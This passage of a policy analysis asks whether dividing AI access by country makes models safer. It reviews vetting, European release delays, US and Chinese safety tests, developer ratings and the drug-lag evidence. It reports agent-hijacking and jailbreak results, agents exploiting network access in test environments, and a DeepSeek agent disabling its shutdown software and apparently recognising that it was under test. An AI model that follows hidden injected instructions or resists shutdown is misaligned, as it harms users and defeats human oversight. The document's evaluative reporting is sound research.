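A developer can often limit the danger without excluding a whole country. Suppose the developer in the cyber example replaces the country block with vetting and admits foreign defenders and researchers who pass. Suppose also that vetting prevents 70 per cent of the potential harm, and that L falls to 10 and D to 20. Vetting then prevents 560 units of misuse at release, while L and D total 30. If a similar model is downloadable, it still prevents 70 units. These numbers are also invented, but vetting is better than the block whatever the values, as long as it stops more attackers and admits more honest users.

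Vetted foreign partners can protect their own systems and report faults, as members of Project Glasswing do. But they reveal little about how ordinary people use a model, and they may not study the model itself. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, received Mythos for defensive use only. A developer could require partners to give feedback on the model's behaviour as a condition of access. Large institutions also pass vetting more easily than independent researchers or small hospitals, so the developer would need a route for applicants without lawyers.

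Foreign government testers can examine an unreleased model and look for dangers that matter in their own country. Giving access to a few dozen people under a confidentiality agreement carries much less risk of misuse than a public release. However, a group this small cannot match the variety of millions of users, and the testers' access may depend on the developer's government, as Britain's did in 2026.

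**Weaker public versions** keep the most users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a fault that a Fable user in Nairobi reports may help Anthropic correct both. But public users cannot find faults in abilities that the safeguards block, which are the abilities most likely to cause serious harm. Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work, which could push defenders towards a model without them.

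Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. With that information, it could comply with another order like June's by excluding foreigners more precisely instead of shutting everyone out. That would also make a restriction by nationality easier to impose and keep in place. A government could give such a restriction an expiry date and renew the restriction only if its testers found that no downloadable model could do the same dangerous tasks.

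## Evidence on safety outcomes in divided markets

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study measuring whether past government restrictions have made AI safer or more dangerous. The closest evidence comes from a study of delays in American models reaching Europe, tests and ratings of Chinese and American developers, and research on medicines that went on sale in one country long before another.

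### What a convincing test would need

The restriction should have a cause unrelated to the model's safety. If a government blocks the models it considers most dangerous, and researchers later find that blocked models do more harm than others, that could simply mean the government chose well. A dispute over whether a company may train on Europeans' photographs is a better starting point, because it has little to do with whether the model would help someone break into a bank.

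Researchers also need a comparison group. To find out whether people in an excluded country suffer more harm, they can compare it with a similar country that kept its access. That comparison can't show whether the model itself got worse, because both countries are dealing with the same model. To find that out, they have to compare how long different faults in the model last. If losing German users matters, faults that mainly Germans would trigger should start to last longer than those that mainly Japanese users would trigger.

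Suppose the typical German fault lasted 20 days before the restriction and 35 days after it, while the typical Japanese fault went from 22 days to 27. Something else, perhaps a shortage of staff, slowed all repairs by about five days. The rest of the German increase is the estimated effect of the restriction:

(35 − 20) − (27 − 22) = 10 days

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It depends on the assumption that German and Japanese faults would have changed alike without the restriction.

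Researchers have to measure repair time from the day a fault enters the model, not from the first report. A geographic restriction reduces the number of reports, and a fault that nobody reports has no recorded repair time. The average repair time for reported faults could therefore improve while unreported ones accumulate. Running the same tests on every version of the model would avoid this, because researchers could record when each fault appears and disappears.

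Meta nearly created a suitable case in 2024. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta withheld its multimodal Llama model from the EU but planned to offer it in Britain, which applies much the same privacy law. But Meta publishes its weights, so it could not have observed how Britons used their copies and had little to learn from either population. A hosted model withheld for the same reason would be a better test.

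A developer could also run an experiment. For example, if OpenAI already planned to launch a model in 20 countries over two months, it could randomize the order and compare how soon it found local faults in each country. This would measure the effect of a short delay, though not of permanent exclusion. The suspension of June 2026 doesn't allow such a comparison between countries, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone at once.

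### Promises, disclosures and incident counts

Policies and commitments are easier to count than harm, but they are an unreliable measure of safety because companies can change them without changing any model. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

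In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those results were public by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. These counts measure openness, and the companies may have run other tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

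The percentage also depends on how many sizes and versions of a model a company releases, because SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to the others. A company that released a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would score 10 per cent, while a company that released one barely tested model and published the result would score 100 per cent. According to the news site Arab 48, SemiAnalysis itself warned against using these rates to rank companies by safety.

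Incident counts have a similar problem, because they depend on the share of incidents that become public. Suppose one country has 100 serious incidents a year and 5 per cent become public, while another has 50 and 20 per cent become public. The public record shows five incidents in the first country and ten in the second, so the safer country looks twice as dangerous.

Neither China nor the United States has a comprehensive national rule that requires developers to tell the public about serious AI incidents. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents only to the authorities. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a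 properly secured environment or harmed an outside organisation. That could mean no such incident has happened, or that no company has disclosed one.

Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, also describes how Z.ai published and later removed a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found. Z.ai now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state databases. A researcher who counted entries on the website would have seen the number fall to zero without any change in the model.

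### How late models reach Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the most systematic study of access restrictions so far, though it has not been formally peer reviewed. John Lidiard, a policy researcher at GovAI, co-wrote it. The press covered the study in the summer of 2026, in Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, and a few days later in Markeviciute (2026), *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, on Euronews.

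The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

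GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, evidently counting a model twice if both markets were affected, since 11 and 7 per cent of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, was the main regulatory obstacle and affected images, audio and video more than text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though most of the period studied came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

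GovAI's summary gives the length of only one delay, that of Claude 3 Opus. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version while it was the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. European developers could use the API from the same day as Americans, so during that time Anthropic lacked European consumers' conversations but still had European use through the API. Users in Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

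GovAI's researchers recorded when models became available and why they were late, but they did not measure safety or compare faults, misuse or repair times. They also did not measure adoption, although Markeviciute's article describes data protection rules as stalling it. The percentages combine late releases with models that never arrived, so they don't show how much use the developers lost.

GovAI found that release delays in Europe became less common over time, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Any loss of European feedback through privacy law must therefore have been small by then. Europeans still lacked access to models, such as Mythos Preview, that developers gave only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

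The causes are less certain than the dates, because the researchers had to work from public sources. A company that dislikes a regulation has a reason to blame it in public, even if its product was not ready.

Defenders of European rules argue that the rules also lead to better products. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives the example of X, which agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish regulator took it to court. Europeans gained privacy, but the example does not show whether Grok became harder to misuse.

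### Tests of Chinese and American models

#### DeepSeek in 2025

The US government's CAISI published the best-known comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including GPT-5 and Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Two of the results concern resistance to misuse.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. It found that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

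These differences are too large to be sampling error, but CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Department of Commerce and its duties include helping to advance American leadership in AI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

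The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made a similar point about CAISI's interest when the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI reported that China was falling further behind in capability, while an index by the research company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. But CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to select only unflattering ones.

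FAR.AI, which has no obvious stake in the trade dispute, tested the same model's safeguards that month. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked the safeguards with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and judged them brittle. Their result makes it less likely that CAISI's earlier findings came only from its political position.

#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026

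CAISI's next detailed comparison was less flattering to the American side. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, describes the Chinese model's safeguards as mixed:

- **Hijacking.** CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and task, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. Against attacks that software developed specially for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.
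- **Malicious requests about hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Writing exploits.** On ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, without any stated bad intention, it never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

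Ten tasks is a small sample, and if GLM-5.2 refused a quarter of such tasks, it would still accept all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10). The hacking result also shows how much the wording of a test matters, because the same model looks careless unless users announce their intentions.

A larger problem is that CAISI tested the American models with the classifiers that protect their public versions, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models from downloaded weights with no extra safeguards. It did not test Z.ai's own service, where the results might differ. The comparison is sensible for a company that wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it does not show how carefully Z.ai protects its hosted customers. It also understates the danger from downloaded models, since anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests.

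Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure their full abilities, so the report does not compare safeguards. The danger also depends on how capable a model is, and Kimi K3 was less capable in these tests than the strongest American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for those models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while those models did so for an average of 20.

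#### Chinese tests

Chinese institutes test models too, and some of their findings are critical. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published safety results for 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT placed one model in its safest class, three at low risk, nine at medium risk and two at high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The tests included no American models.

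CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, which may make companies more willing to take part but prevents customers from using the results to avoid the worst models. It reported, for instance, that one unnamed Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent under attack. That could be an increase from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60.

American and Chinese testers also disagree about what counts as a fault. When CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek R1, they found that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and counted this as a risk. CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that they did so four times as often as American models. A model trained to follow the official line on a sensitive subject might do better on the Chinese test and worse on the American one,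 so an overall safety score that included such questions would partly measure politics. Results can also depend on the language used. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but fairly uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually open assessment of agents based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several of the 34 evaluations, including tests of blackmail. But in 39 per cent of tests where it was warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down. It did so in 2 per cent of tests when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown (Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026)).

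Fangcun said it received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The improvement over earlier versions shows that a Chinese developer can make a model safer in a divided market. It is unknown whether the model would have improved faster in an undivided one.

### Ratings of developers

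The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts used public data and survey answers from the companies to assess nine companies in six areas, including current harms and information sharing. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

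The three companies that failed were the American company xAI, with a score of 0.65, the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 0.47 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*), and the French company Mistral, which came last. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, ranked above xAI. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), had put the main divide between the same three leaders and all the other companies, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies.

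Market access does not easily explain this pattern. Mistral and xAI can sell in both Europe and the United States and still received failing grades. Access to many customers may help a developer learn, but it does not make it adopt the practices that the reviewers look for.

However, the grades are judgements about companies' practices and depend heavily on what the companies disclose. In the winter edition, ten indicators covered information sharing and four covered safety frameworks. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the summer survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the method does not suit a company that publishes its models for others to modify. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists reputational pressure on the companies it rates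 as one of its aims, which low grades serve better than high ones.

### Other explanations for the gap

The 2025 tests leave little doubt that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than the best American ones. Differences between the companies and their countries could explain this, even if market fragmentation caused no loss of users or information.

Resources are one such difference. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, a tiny fraction of what the leading American developers earned. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. If a shortage of chips or money left them with less to spend on safety training, that would be an effect of chip controls or of being a smaller company, not evidence that losing users makes models less safe.

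The law also differs. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. A Chinese company may therefore work harder to control political content than to prevent its models from helping with biological weapons, because political content can get it into trouble with regulators.

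The leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are downloadable, as National Law Review points out, so comparing the countries also means comparing two ways of distributing a model. Researchers could separate the effect of country from that of distribution by comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that CAISI included in its 2025 evaluation, and running both without extra safeguards. They could also compare Chinese hosted services with American ones.

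If lost users or lost information had caused the gap, it should be widest for faults that a developer could discover only with foreign users' help. But the 94 per cent figure comes from openly malicious requests and a common jailbreaking technique, which DeepSeek's staff could have tried themselves. Different priorities or a lack of resources explain their failure to stop it better than missing customers do. Faults in less common languages would be more informative, but the scores that Ma and colleagues published for 18 languages are only loosely related to a model's country of origin. FAR.AI found a hundredfold gap in jailbreak costs between American models, so a large difference can arise without fragmentation.

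None of this rules out an effect of fragmentation. A developer with few users abroad may be slower to find faults there and have less money to repair them. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to follow the same developers over time and check whether the gap changed after a restriction began.

### What happened with medicines

There are decades of data on medicines that reached some countries before others, but not yet on AI products that did. Regulators require tests before a medicine goes on sale, but rare side effects often appear only when many people take it. If a drug goes on sale in Germany before the United States, American doctors can learn from German patients' experience with it.

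The most famous case is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of European babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The United States suffered far less because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug, according to Henninger's *Drug Lag*. Congress then gave the FDA power to demand proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics complained for years afterwards that Americans waited too long for new treatments, a delay known as the drug lag.

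In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, the economist Mary Olson (2013) examined whether the wait had made Americans safer. She used data on adverse reactions to measure the risks that emerged after approval for drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. She then related these risks to how long each drug had already been on sale abroad and whether it launched first in the United States.

Drugs with a longer lag had lower risks after approval. Olson concludes that information from experience in foreign markets helped protect American patients. It could have led doctors to change doses or avoid giving a drug to vulnerable people. Some of the protection may also have come from makers giving up on the American market after their drugs ran into trouble abroad. The study leaves out those drugs because it covers only drugs that the FDA approved.

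Olson's other result seems to point the opposite way. Drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, even though American patients were the first to take them. She calls this surprising and suggests that a first launch in the United States may be a sign of a better application. For example, a company with strong evidence might go straight to the FDA, while one with weaker evidence might start elsewhere.

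The same kind of selection could mislead researchers who study AI. If developers hold back their riskiest products from Europe because of its laws, Europeans will use safer products on average even if nobody learns anything from the delay. To measure how much people benefit from others' earlier experience with a model, researchers would have to compare similar models released after different delays.

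#### What carries over to AI

Olson's first result supports staggered release, but regions served later benefit only if reports reach someone who can act on them. This is easy when one developer hosts the model for both regions, because its engineers can repair a fault reported in the United States before releasing the model in Europe. It is much harder when the regions use different developers' models. A DeepSeek user's bad experience helps OpenAI's customers only if DeepSeek or the user makes it known and OpenAI's model has a similar fault.

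Staggered release can also move harm from one region to another without reducing it. Suppose a developer recognises a fault only after 1,000 failures, and Europeans would normally suffer 200 of them. If Europe receives the model only after the repair, people elsewhere suffer those 200 failures instead. Olson measured the gain to Americans from waiting, not the total harm to patients in all countries.

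Her study also leaves out people who became sicker or died while they waited for a drug. The equivalent in AI would be a hospital that could not use a model to repair its software, or a user who turned to a less safe model while waiting. A full account of a delay would include these harms.

A drug may stay in use for decades, so a country that waits two years for a safer version still has a long time to benefit from it. But a successor may replace an AI model within months, so the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus could have taken up much of its time as the leading model.

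Medicines also differ from AI because a drug taken in only one country does not harm people elsewhere, while criminals can use an AI model against people in countries that do not have it. Software security, the other precedent with long records, is closer to AI because it also involves attackers, but the Atlantic Council's study of it counted who reported flaws and did not measure how much harm followed.

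### The evidence compared

The third column gives the direction of each result as it bears on the claim that dividing access makes AI less safe.

| Evidence | What it measured | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European release delays (GovAI, 2026) | Availability of 375 releases and likely causes of delay | None, since it has no safety outcome | Researchers inferred causes from public sources |
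| Tests of DeepSeek (CAISI, 2025) | Hijacking and jailbreaks | American models much harder to misuse, for reasons that may have nothing to do with access | The tester's duties include advancing American AI |
| Test of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) | Hijacking, and refusals on hacking and biology | Mixed | American models had extra safeguards switched on |
| Test of Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) | Mainly hacking ability | None, since it does not compare safeguards | American models had their classifiers switched off |
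| CAICT's tests (ChinAI, 2025) | Risk classes for 15 Chinese models that write code | None, since it includes no American models | Most results are anonymous |
| Fangcun's tests (Geo News, 2026) | Behaviour of DeepSeek agents | Weakly against: safety improved in a divided market | The model often recognised the tests |
| Ratings of developers (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Company practices and disclosure | Weakly against: companies from all three regions failed | Grades reward openness and rest on judgement |
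| Published test results (SemiAnalysis, in The Indian Express, 2026) | Share of Chinese releases with a public safety result | None | Measures disclosure, with no American figure |
| Medicines (Olson, 2013) | Adverse reactions to drugs approved in the United States | Mixed: reports from abroad protect people, but so can a later launch | Companies chose where to launch first |
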